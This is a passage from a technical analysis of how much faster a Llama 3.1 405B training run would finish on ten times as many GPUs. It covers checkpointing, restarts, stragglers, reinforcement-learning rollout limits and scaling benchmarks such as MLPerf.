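| Pause per checkpoint | 16,384 GPUs | 163,840 GPUs |
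|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | Save every 12 minutes, lose 6.6% | Save every 3.9 minutes, lose 21% |
| 2.4 seconds | Save every 3.9 minutes, lose 2.1% | Save every 74 seconds, lose 6.6% |
| 0.32 seconds | Save every 84 seconds, lose 0.8% | Save every 27 seconds, lose 2.4% |

The 0.32 seconds is Epoch AI's estimate for a method that doesn't wait for storage. Each GPU instead sends its 4 gigabytes of state to the memory of four other GPUs over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second. If a machine breaks, its replacement copies the state from one of the four. Google DeepMind described a similar method for its Gemini models. The run still needs occasional checkpoints in storage in case a power cut stops the whole cluster.

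The Young-Daly formula gives a short interval between saves when each save pauses training very briefly. If background copying cut the pause to 0.01 seconds, the best interval on 163,840 GPUs would be under 5 seconds, or seven to eight steps. *The Checkpoint Tax at 16k GPUs*, a blog post, calls the formula the wrong tool for large clusters because recent methods save at every step or every few steps. But the formula can account for frequent saving if *c* is only the time that training stops, rather than the full writing time.

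### The time a restart takes

The loss formula doesn't include the restart itself, when the system has to find the broken machine, replace it, load the checkpoint and reconnect the GPUs. At any moment, the cluster has finished restarting only if no interruption has occurred within the last restart time. If interruptions arrive at random, the probability of this is

share of time not spent restarting = e^(−restart time / M)

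The next table combines this with the losses for a 2.4-second checkpoint pause, using Llama's interruption rate. The times in days assume that the larger cluster would otherwise be exactly ten times faster.

| Restart time | 16,384 GPUs | 163,840 GPUs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% productive, 70 days | 89% productive, 7.6 days | 9.1 times |
| 5 minutes | 95% productive, 71 days | 71% productive, 9.5 days | 7.5 times |
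| 10 minutes | 93% productive, 73 days | 55% productive, 12.4 days | 5.9 times |

Restarts matter so much because the number of interruptions depends on the total GPU-hours. A run of 27 million GPU-hours would have about 525 interruptions on either cluster. Each minute of restart time therefore adds almost nine hours to the run, which is a small part of 68 days but more than 5% of 6.8 days.

A larger cluster also takes longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program has to prepare its data and compile code. Restarting 98,000 H100s took up to 10 minutes in total, even after considerable work to speed it up.

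Salpekar's team estimated that a cluster of this size would have a failure every 18 minutes. That leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. The 44% is probably too low, because it assumes evenly spaced failures. Random failures sometimes happen during a restart already under way, and the formula above, which allows for this, gives 57%. The 18-minute estimate may also be too short. Scaling up the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU run gives a failure every 51 minutes, which would leave 82% of the time for training. A new cluster could well be less reliable than an established one, so the true figure may lie in between.

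### Spare machines and partial restarts

Keeping spare machines ready avoids waiting for a replacement. Without them, Meta's scheduling system could take up to five minutes to assign new servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare servers for the 60 in use to train K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model. A large cluster needs proportionally fewer spares. At Llama's interruption rate, 163,840 GPUs would lose about 78 servers a day, so if each repair took a day, about 0.4% of the servers would be out for repair at any time.

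Moderately sized clusters lose little time if they restart quickly. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta's 32,000-GPU run reached 95% to 97%.

For larger clusters, Meta developed a way to continue training without the failed machines. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model and the optimiser's data. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the other 11 keep training with a smaller batch. When the group is ready to return, it copies the current weights from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress. After that step, all 12 groups have the same weights again.

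In the full-scale test, the other groups stopped for about three minutes when one group failed and for another 100 seconds when it came back. Two faults that the team says it can avoid caused 90 seconds of this, so its calculation assumes three minutes in total. In a cycle of 18 minutes, all the groups work for 8 minutes and 11 of the 12 work for 7 minutes:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

Using the stops as measured would give about 71%. The team ran this test only once and planned to repeat it with the faults corrected.

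Dropping a group changes the batch size, which could affect what the model learns. The team tested this on 256 GPUs, using models with 3 billion active parameters and 500 billion tokens of text. Even when three groups were missing for 4,000 steps at a time, the models ended up about as good as those trained without failures. The result is encouraging, but these models were much smaller than the one in the full-scale test, which had several trillion parameters.

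Smaller groups would lose less computing power at each failure. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also about Meta's system, describes groups of about 4,000 GPUs. But every group has to store all the weights and optimiser data, so smaller groups leave less memory for other uses. Meta's original Llama run couldn't have used this method without changes, because it spread a single set of optimiser data across all 128 copies of the model.

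A cluster can also calculate some gradients more than once, so that a failure doesn't lose any. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group of GPUs some of the other groups' text as a reserve to process only when needed. In simulations of 600,000 GPUs, this took 40% to 50% less time than duplicating everything. It still required two to three times the usual calculation, so it makes sense only if restarts would otherwise take up more than half the time. Lee's team expects such conditions at 600,000 GPUs, where a failure would occur every 5 minutes and a restart would take over an hour.

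It's hard to tell which remedy works best. *FailBench* (2026) introduces a common test for eight of them and notes that no earlier study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures. Companies also measure effective training time on different hardware, so ByteDance's 97% and Meta's 80% don't show whose method is better.

### Whether breakdowns limit the size of a cluster

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit AI training. If saving a checkpoint pauses training for 2.5 seconds, the time between failures would fall to 2.5 seconds only at about 70 million GPUs. Saving checkpoints to other GPUs' memory would raise that number to about 560 million, and larger models on larger clusters would raise it further.

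However, these limits leave out restart time. Epoch AI estimates that recovery took about 5 minutes in the Llama run. At the same failure rate, a cluster of about 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of the 70 million, would have a failure every 5 minutes on average. If it restarted completely after every failure, it would spend most of its time restarting. With 10-minute restarts, this would happen at about 300,000 GPUs.

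Epoch AI is probably right that there is no fundamental limit, because healthy GPUs don't have to restart when another fails. Meta's test with 98,000 GPUs shows that most of them can keep running. But a developer has to build a system that allows this before a very large cluster is useful, and a forecast should include the time that system still loses. For 163,840 GPUs, Llama's interruption rate gives almost the same 18-minute cycle as Meta's calculation, so 70% to 80% productive time is a reasonable estimate. At the lower interruption rate of the 32,000-GPU run, Meta's method would reach about 88% productive time.

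### Waiting for the slowest GPU

A GPU that is slow but still working can also hold up a synchronous run, because the other GPUs have to wait for it at every step. Engineers call such a GPU or machine a straggler.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. The researchers recorded how long the operations took, then simulated each job as if all operations of the same type took equal time. The difference between the actual and simulated times showed how much the stragglers slowed the job.

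Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. In the worst 1% of jobs, they wasted at least 45% of GPU-hours. Most steps in an affected job were slow by a similar amount, which suggests lasting causes rather than occasional accidents.

Uneven work was a much more common cause than faulty machines. In 39% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last pipeline stage, which has extra work besides its layers (the reason Meta gave Llama's last stage one layer fewer). Another cause was the mixture of long and short documents. A document of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much attention computation as 32 documents of 1,000 tokens. This affected about 21% of jobs, slowing them by an average factor of 1.34. (In reinforcement learning, answers of different lengths cause a similar problem.)

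Faulty machines explained most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Larger clusters are more likely to contain a faulty machine. If one GPU in 100,000 were badly slowed at any time, a cluster of 16,384 would contain at least one slow GPU 15% of the time, and a cluster of 163,840 would do so 81% of the time. Ordinary random variation matters less. If step times varied between GPUs with a standard deviation of 1%, the slowest GPU would typically be 4% slower than average in the smaller cluster and 4.5% slower in the larger one.

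Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, but a very large cluster could still be affected. Only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, and engineers watched the largest jobs more closely than the others. Jobs with long documents, which slowed down the most, also tended to be small.

Shorter steps would make some delays more serious. Python programs occasionally pause to free unused memory, and Lin's team found that these pauses held up many jobs because different GPUs paused at different times. A 0.1-second pause adds 1.6% to a 6.3-second step but 16% to a 0.63-second step. Engineers can make all the GPUs pause together every few hundred steps, but on the larger cluster they would also have to find and remove many other small delays that hardly mattered in Meta's original run.

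## Reinforcement learning: waiting for the longest answer

In pretraining, the model learns from existing text. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on answers it writes itself. Each answer takes time to write, and adding GPUs does little to speed it up.

### The cycle and its minimum length

Each RL step starts with a set of problems. The model writes several rollouts (answers or sequences of actions) for each one. A program then scores the rollouts, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running tests on code. Finally, an update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, and the next step begins with the new weights. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 48 maths problems per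 step, with 16 rollouts for each.

In pretraining, the GPUs can process all 8,192 tokens of a sequence at once because the text is known in advance. In a rollout, the model has to choose token 500 before it can calculate token 501. Ten times as many GPUs can therefore write ten times as many rollouts at once, but the longest one takes about as long as before. If every update waits for all the rollouts,

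minimum time = number of steps × tokens in the longest rollout × time per token

At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 1,000 seconds, so 10,000 consecutive training steps that each wait for a rollout of that length take 116 days. This length is realistic for hard problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer for reasoning models.

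Khatri's largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Divided perfectly among 16,384 GPUs, the work would take 6 hours. But Khatri's standard settings allow about 14,000 generated tokens per rollout. If each rollout generated 100 tokens per second and at least one per step reached that limit, waiting for the longest rollout in every step would take 12 days in total.

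Using tools and running tests add to the minimum time. If a model writing software runs 20 tests of one minute each during the longest rollout, the step in the example takes 2,200 seconds instead of 1,000, and the run takes 255 days. Faster GPUs don't shorten a test that runs on an ordinary processor, or an experiment in the physical world.

### Why generation leaves GPUs idle

To write one token, the GPUs have to read every weight from memory (apart from unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model). Stored at one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s needs at least 15 milliseconds to read that much, so it can't write a rollout faster than about 66 tokens per second.

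Each time the GPUs read the weights, they can use each weight for many rollouts before fetching the next. An H100 can generate about 300 rollouts at once before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Below that number, removing rollouts from a GPU barely speeds up the rest.

Suppose 16 copies of a model write 1,024 rollouts, or 64 each. With 160 copies, each would write only six or seven, but would take almost as long per token. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *PipelineRL* on an H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model. Tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128, so dividing a fixed set of rollouts among more GPUs mostly wastes capacity.

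Rollouts vary greatly in length. *BatchGen* (2026) describes RL steps with 256 rollouts on 16 GPUs, in which the last few rollouts took up 30% to 80% of the generation time. During that period, on average, at most one rollout was active for every two GPUs. Generation as a whole takes 50% to 76% of each step's time in *TAILROLL* (2026) and over 70% in *ROSE* (2026).

*ROSE* also tested adding GPUs when training agents, which are models that take actions over many turns. Generation time fell only from 607 to 435 seconds, even though agents are a favourable case. They repeatedly process new text from their environment, and GPUs can share that work more easily than the writing of one long answer.

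### Training while the model is still writing

Asynchronous training uses some GPUs to generate rollouts and others to update the weights, so neither group has to wait for the other to finish. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 GPUs to generate rollouts.

*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared asynchronous training with a synchronous version of the same program and with verl, another RL program. For each model, all runs used the same number of GPUs and update steps. The paper estimated verl's training time from its measured speed.

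| Parameters | GPUs | Synchronous AREAL | verl | Asynchronous AREAL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 41.0 hours | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.3 to 2.8 times |
| 7 billion | 192 | 57.7 hours | 52.1 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.1 to 2.3 times |
| 14 billion | 256 | 48.8 hours | 44.4 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.0 to 2.2 times |
| 32 billion | 384 | 51.1 hours | 46.4 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.5 to 1.6 times |

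On maths and programming tests, the models trained asynchronously scored about as well as those trained synchronously. Throughput rose roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512.

*LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's system, reports a much larger speed-up of up to 10.7 times for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. But the comparison was with an older type of system that generates answers and trains on the same GPUs. Meta also made other changes, including to how it divides the model and stores the weights, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of asynchronous training alone.

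Separating the two groups of GPUs creates more data traffic, because the GPUs that write answers need new weights after each update. *LlamaRL* reports that this transfer takes about 2 seconds for models of several terabytes. Another program, OpenRLHF, took 111 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta's team estimated that it would take over 900 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter model. Such a slow transfer could cancel the benefit of asynchronous training.

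### Changing the weights in mid-rollout

A further improvement is to update the weights during a rollout. The GPUs generating the rollout pause, load the new weights and continue from the last token, so one rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. A new rollout can start whenever one ends, which keeps the number of simultaneous rollouts high.

Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 128 H100s and reached the same reward about twice as fast as with conventional RL. The conventional baseline generated enough rollouts for 32 updates before each round of training. They estimated the baseline's speed from measurements on fewer GPUs, so the factor of two is approximate. In Fu's experiments, interrupting rollouts to load new weights, instead of waiting for them to finish, raised generation throughput by 12% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and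 17% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The drawback is that the model learns from text generated by an older version of itself. The lag is the number of updates between the version that generated a token and the version now being trained. When the lag is large, an update may encourage choices that suited the old version but that the current one would rarely make. Developers partly correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the two versions and adjusting that token's influence on the update.

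Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the lag, with and without their correction for old data. The scores below are percentages on AIME 2024, an American maths competition.

| Maximum lag in steps | Tokens per second used in training | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
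| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 397,000 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Most of the speed-up came from the first two steps of lag, and the corrected scores did not clearly fall until the lag reached 16 steps. Khatri and colleagues also found that lags of 4 and 8 steps worked equally well. Some developers are more cautious about lag. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes updating weights mid-rollout but limiting the age of rollouts to one step.

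On a much larger cluster, the permitted lag becomes more important. If a rollout takes 1,000 seconds and may span eight updates, the updates can be 125 seconds apart. So for a lag of at least one step,

minimum time = number of steps × time for the longest rollout / maximum lag

With a lag of eight steps, the illustrative run could finish in about 14 days instead of 116. But Piché and colleagues point out that doubling the GPUs also doubles the lag of a rollout's earliest tokens, because updates come twice as often while the rollout takes just as long. A run with a lag of one step would have a lag of about ten on ten times the GPUs, slightly more than the eight that worked well in these experiments. If the run already had a lag of eight, the larger cluster couldn't speed it up much without harming what the model learns.

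### Shorter rollouts and faster writing

A developer can also stop long rollouts early. Khatri and colleagues kept most rollouts within the length limit by inserting a sentence telling the model that its time was up and that it should give its final answer. In runs where 10% to 15% of rollouts still hit the limit, training usually became unstable and didn't recover without intervention.

Short token limits also lower the final model's performance. When Khatri's team raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the success rate that their fitted curve approaches rose from 61% to 64.5%. But the run took about 11,300 GPU-hours, rather than 2,500, to achieve half of its eventual improvement. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the longest rollouts are often the most valuable for training, so discarding them could be especially harmful.

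The program can save an unfinished rollout and continue it in the next step instead of discarding it. *LlamaRL* combines this with asynchronous training. But the saved part gets older with every update, and systems that strictly limit lag eventually discard it, as *Li²SAO* (2026) describes. *DORA* instead keeps several versions of the model running at once, so long rollouts don't force all the GPUs to wait for a common version.

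Generating answers faster avoids the problem of old data. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one pass, so the GPUs read the weights once for several tokens. When the decoding is exact, it doesn't change the probability of any answer. *SRT* (2026) takes its guesses from earlier answers to the same question, which often resemble the new one. *BubbleSpec* (2026) uses idle GPUs to write draft answers to the next batch of problems. The gain depends on how many guesses are right. Generation took 65% of the time in *SRT*'s measurements, so doubling generation speed would make a synchronous run 1.5 times faster, and instant generation would make it only 2.9 times faster.

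*BatchGen* proposes using idle GPUs more directly, by dividing the model's weights among them when only a few rollouts remain. In the Llama example, 80 GPUs could read the weights in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 15. But each token also needs at least 252 matrix multiplications in sequence, which take about 2.3 milliseconds at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 9 microseconds each. Together, these times limit generation to about 260 tokens per second, and communication between ten servers would lower that further. *LlamaRL* reports that smaller groups of GPUs often generate faster for this reason, especially when the alternative is a group of more than eight GPUs.

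For the illustrative run, the remedies change the minimum time as follows:

| Method | Minimum time per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every rollout | 1,000 seconds | 116 days |
| Two tokens per pass | 500 seconds | 58 days |
| Stop rollouts at 32,000 tokens | 320 seconds | 37 days |
| Lag of up to eight steps | 125 seconds | 14 days |
| Lag of up to eight steps and two tokens per pass | 63 seconds | 7 days |

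Reducing the number of steps would also help. Larger batches do this in pretraining, but there is little evidence that they do so in RL. When Khatri's team increased the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts, the change seems to have produced a better model but not a faster run. The eventual success rate rose from 61% to 64.5%, but the run took 4.3 times as many GPU-hours to make half of its improvement, with only 2.7 times as many rollouts per step.

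### How much of the compute goes into reinforcement learning

Few developers disclose RL's share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, whose RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. They also note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, the software company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pretraining. If that is right, RL can be the larger part of a project, but one coding model is weak evidence about the average.

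*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result can safely be extrapolated to models a thousand times larger.

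RL's share of compute also understates its share of GPU time. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the middle of each range, an RL stage with 20% of the compute would need a third of the GPU-hours.

Adding GPUs cannot shorten a reinforcement learning (RL) run that is already at its minimum time, which limits how much they can speed up the whole project. Suppose pretraining takes 68 days and such an RL run takes 30. If ten times as many GPUs cut pretraining to 10 days, the two stages together would take 40 days instead of 98, making the project about 2.5 times faster.

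## Putting the estimate together and checking it against real runs

The limits on batch size, communication and reliability combine into one formula for a pretraining run:

wall-clock time = number of steps × time per step / productive share

The productive share is the fraction of calendar time in which the cluster makes progress, rather than saving checkpoints, restarting or repeating lost work.

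### The procedure

1. Choose a batch size and compare it with the critical batch size for the planned amount of text.
2. Calculate how many steps and tokens the run needs at that batch size to reach the intended loss.
3. Find a division of the batch that keeps all the GPUs busy. The numbers of ways of splitting the work must multiply to the number of GPUs. Chu and colleagues also prefer to give each copy of the model at least as many sequences as it has pipeline stages.
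4. Add up the time per step, which is the calculation at a realistic utilisation plus any transfers that don't overlap with it.
5. Multiply the number of steps by the time per step, and divide by the productive share.

A developer may have to repeat the first three steps, because a batch that is efficient for learning can be too small to divide among the available GPUs.

### The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

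With the same batch of 16.8 million tokens, the run still needs 0.93 million steps. Adding ten-way context parallelism to Meta's original division of the work keeps the 163,840 GPUs as busy as the original ones. If the exchange of gradients and weights fully overlaps with calculation, a step takes 0.66 seconds.

If the GPUs overlap none of this communication with computation, a step takes 1.00 second rather than the 0.89 seconds estimated earlier. The earlier estimate assumed two bytes per value, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta summed gradients across the copies of the model in a four-byte format to keep training stable. Each GPU therefore receives 19 gigabytes per step instead of 12.6, which takes 0.38 seconds.

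With ten times the batch, Meta could keep its original division and use 1,280 copies of the model instead of 128. Each step would still take 6.3 seconds, but the run would need about 0.2 million steps. The range in the table below comes from the different estimates of the critical batch size, excluding the deliberately pessimistic one.

| | Meta's run | Same batch | 2.5 times the batch | Ten times the batch |
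|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,384 | 163,840 | 163,840 | 163,840 |
| Number of steps | 0.93 million | 0.93 million | 0.44 million | about 0.2 million |
| Time per step | 6.3 s | 0.66 to 1.00 s | 1.6 to 1.9 s | 6.3 s |
| Time without interruptions | 68 days | 7.1 to 10.8 days | 8.2 to 9.7 days | 14 to 17 days |
| Productive share | 95% | 70% to 80% | 70% to 80% | 70% to 80% |
| Wall-clock time | 71 days | 9 to 15 days | 10 to 14 days | 17 to 24 days |
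| Speed-up | | 4.6 to 8.0 times | 5.1 to 6.9 times | 2.9 to 4.2 times |

So ten times as many GPUs would probably make the run five to eight times faster if Meta kept the batch size the same, and three to four times faster if it made the batch ten times larger. With the same batch size, the larger cluster would use 35 to 61 million GPU-hours, compared with 28 million for the original run. Meta reports only that its effective training time was above 90%, so the original run could have taken up to 75 days, which would make the speed-ups slightly larger.

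These ranges assume that the network delivers its rated speed, that the GPUs calculate about as efficiently with 819 tokens of each sequence as with 8,192, and that healthy GPUs can continue while others restart. If every failure meant a ten-minute restart of the whole cluster, the same-batch run would take 13 to 20 days. The larger batches also need additional text of similar quality.

The 2.5-times batch has the narrowest range because its steps are long enough to hide most of the communication, yet it needs only 19% more tokens. A developer unsure how well the network will perform should probably choose it over the original batch, even though the original batch's best case is better.

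### Measurements with a fixed batch

The most useful measurements keep the model and batch size the same while adding GPUs. Strong-scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of GPUs increased, so a job that runs 1.8 times as fast on twice the GPUs has an efficiency of 90%.

Meta's change from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs provides one such measurement. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a ByteDance training system, gives another for a 175-billion-parameter model. Utilisation fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288, with the batch size fixed at 6,144 sequences.

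*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. The team tested it on 32 to 4,096 GPUs with the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, the same size as Meta's. Strong-scaling efficiency was about 80% at 4,096 GPUs.

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues shrank the work per GPU much further. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch and chose the best way to divide the work for each cluster size. Utilisation fell from 40% on 16 H100s to less than 15% on 256.

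| Measurement | GPUs | Speed-up | Efficiency | Step time on the larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8,192 to 16,384 | 1.86 times | 93% | 6.2 s |
| *MegaScale* | 3,072 to 12,288 | 3.7 times | 93% | about 6 s |
| Coles and colleagues | up to 4,096 | | about 80% | 5.7 s |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 16 to 256 | less than 6 times | less than 38% | at least 0.15 s |

The step times are calculations from the reported throughput or utilisation. For *MegaScale*, the calculation assumes sequences of 2,048 tokens and A100 GPUs.

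In the three measurements with good efficiency, a step on the larger cluster still took about 6 seconds. These measurements therefore support the assumption that a very large cluster can run efficiently when each GPU has plenty of work, as it would with ten times the batch size. They are much weaker evidence for the same-batch estimate, in which a step takes a second or less.

Extrapolating from Meta's doubling gives a speedup consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it. If every doubling had an efficiency of 93%, ten times the GPUs would make the run 7.9 times faster before failures, which is inside the estimated range of 6.3 to 9.5 times. But most of Meta's loss came from the pipeline bubble, which would grow much faster than 7% per doubling if Meta kept adding copies of the model. The estimate instead assumes context parallelism, which avoids this growth but adds other overheads.

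Fernandez's experiment is the only one of the four with steps as short as those on the enlarged Llama cluster. On 16 GPUs, where utilisation was still 40%, a step took about 0.9 seconds. Losses became especially noticeable above 32 GPUs, when steps were probably shorter than half a second. This suggests that steps of 0.7 to 1 second needn't ruin utilisation. But coordinating 163,840 GPUs is far harder than coordinating 16, so a developer would have to test the larger configuration before relying on it.

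Fernandez and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs. Utilisation fell by more than 30%, so four times as many GPUs processed text less than 2.8 times as fast. At the 93% per doubling that Meta achieved, the speedup would have been 3.5 times. Differences in the model, the batch and how the work is divided can matter as much as the number of GPUs.

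Good efficiency also takes a lot of engineering. Coles and colleagues found that many small exchanges were slowing their run because each had its own delay, so they combined gradients into fewer, larger transfers. They also had to fix a fault that delayed control messages when the network was busy. An estimate based on hardware specifications describes what a cluster could achieve after this work, so training may be considerably slower during the first weeks on a new cluster.

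### Measurements with a growing batch

Efficiency can fall even when each GPU keeps the same amount of work. In another experiment, Fernandez and colleagues gave each GPU two sequences per step and increased the cluster from 128 to 2,048 GPUs. Throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed text about ten times as fast. Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, so each word took about 50% more energy.

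The main cause was the exchange of weights and gradients in fully sharded data parallelism. Nvidia's communication software arranged the GPUs in a ring, with each GPU passing data to the next, so a larger ring needed more transfers in sequence. Past 128 GPUs, these transfers took longer than the calculation running alongside them, so the GPUs had to wait.

The same delay could affect the enlarged Llama cluster. In all three versions of the estimate, 1,280 GPUs hold the same part of the model and must combine their gradients, compared with 128 in Meta's run. At 10 microseconds per transfer, passing data round a ring of 1,280 GPUs takes about 13 milliseconds. If the GPUs made one pass for gradients and another for weights for each of their eight blocks of layers, the delays would total about 0.2 seconds per step. Meta reports that latency on its network can reach tens of microseconds, and at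 20 microseconds the total would be about 0.4 seconds.

The table's ranges don't include this delay. It would hardly matter in a 6.3-second step, but it could make the shortest steps much longer unless the GPUs overlapped it with other work or used a method with fewer sequential transfers. This is another reason to prefer a moderately larger batch.

Raffi and colleagues compared communication on several types of system, replacing calculation with timed pauses. In their main scaling tests, the total batch size grew with the number of model copies.

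| System | Share of time spent on communication that calculation didn't hide |
|---|---|
| One server with eight A100s | below about 10% |
| One rack with 72 GB300s | up to 41% to 58% in some configurations |
| Supercomputers with many servers | about 30% to more than 60–80%, even with only a few servers |

How the work was divided mattered as much as the system. With plain data parallelism, communication often took more than 70% of the time in the larger tests. It usually took 30% to 50% in combinations with pipeline parallelism, and always less than 10% with fully sharded data parallelism.

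That last result seems to conflict with Fernandez's because the two teams used different versions of the method. Raffi and colleagues divided the weights among groups of only eight GPUs, so most of the exchanges stayed small as the cluster grew. Fernandez and colleagues divided the weights among all the GPUs. Someone who only knows that a developer used "fully sharded data parallelism" can't tell which result to expect.

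Faster GPUs can also make communication a larger share of the run time. Raffi and colleagues found that Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with A100s, hid communication better than systems with faster GPUs because its calculations took longer. JUPITER, a newer German machine, still processed text and images about twice as fast, so a high communication share doesn't mean that a system is slow.

The shares in the table are probably too high for real training. A real program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark on one server. If all the extra time were calculation, a communication share of 40% would fall to 16%. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the individual percentages.

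### MLPerf results for the same model

MLPerf Training is a set of speed tests organised by MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the tests measure how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. Training speed measured this way is more useful than tokens per second, because training with too large a batch takes more tokens to reach the target.

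MLCommons (2025) introduced a Llama 3.1 405B test in round 5.0 of the benchmark. It covers only a small part of a training run. Systems start from an existing checkpoint and train until a later point, which keeps the test short (xpu.pub, *Mario Kart with Llamas*).

In round 5.0, Nvidia reported 121.09 minutes on 512 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. In round 5.1, its best result was 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, and Particle.news' *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training v5.1 With Blackwell Ultra* gives 18.79 minutes on 2,560. The latest results, published in June 2026 as round 6.0, include 7.07 minutes on 8,192 Blackwell GPUs (MLCommons, 2026).

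| Comparison | Increase in GPUs | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 to 5,120 GPUs, both in round 5.1 | 2 times | 1.88 times | 94% |
| 5,120 GPUs in round 5.1 to 8,192 in round 6.0 | 1.6 times | 1.41 times | 88% |
| 2,560 GPUs in round 5.1 to 8,192 in round 6.0 | 3.2 times | 2.66 times | 83% |
| 512 GPUs in round 5.0 to 8,192 in round 6.0 | 16 times | 17.1 times | 107% |

Only the first row compares results from the same round. Nvidia rounded the 10-minute time, so the true efficiency could be anywhere from 89% to 99%. In the other rows, software and number formats may also have changed, which could explain why 16 times the GPUs appear to give a 17-fold speed-up.

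Nvidia acknowledges this in its account of the 10-minute record, which was 2.7 times faster than its best Blackwell result in round 5.0. It attributes the improvement to more than twice as many GPUs and a four-bit number format that speeds up calculation. We can separate the two effects using the 2,560-GPU run, which Particle.news reports was 45% faster than a similar run in the previous round. The format and other changes therefore contributed a factor of about 1.45, and doubling the GPUs contributed 1.88, which multiply to about 2.7.

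The 8,192-GPU run is still impressively efficient. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes a cluster of 128 racks, which is 64 GPUs per rack. Fast links inside each rack carried much of the traffic that Meta's cluster would have sent over its slower network.

But a seven-minute test is too short to include many failures. The record run used about 965 GPU-hours, and at the rate of Meta's run, which had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, it would have about a 2% chance of being interrupted. MLPerf is good evidence about communication and learning over a short period, but a forecaster has to subtract the time lost to failures separately.

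### Questions to ask about a scaling claim

1. Did the job stay the same size? A summary in Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* mentions a weak-scaling efficiency of 99.8%. The job therefore grew with the cluster, and the figure doesn't imply that the same job would finish in proportionally less time.
2. Is the speed in tokens per second or in time to a given loss? Nvidia publishes a recipe for testing Llama 3.1 405B that measures throughput over 50 steps and calculates a training time of about 72 days for a trillion tokens. In its example, the loss after those 50 steps is 11.70, roughly what a model would get by guessing at random among 128,000 tokens. The throughput may be accurate, but the test can't show how well the model learns.
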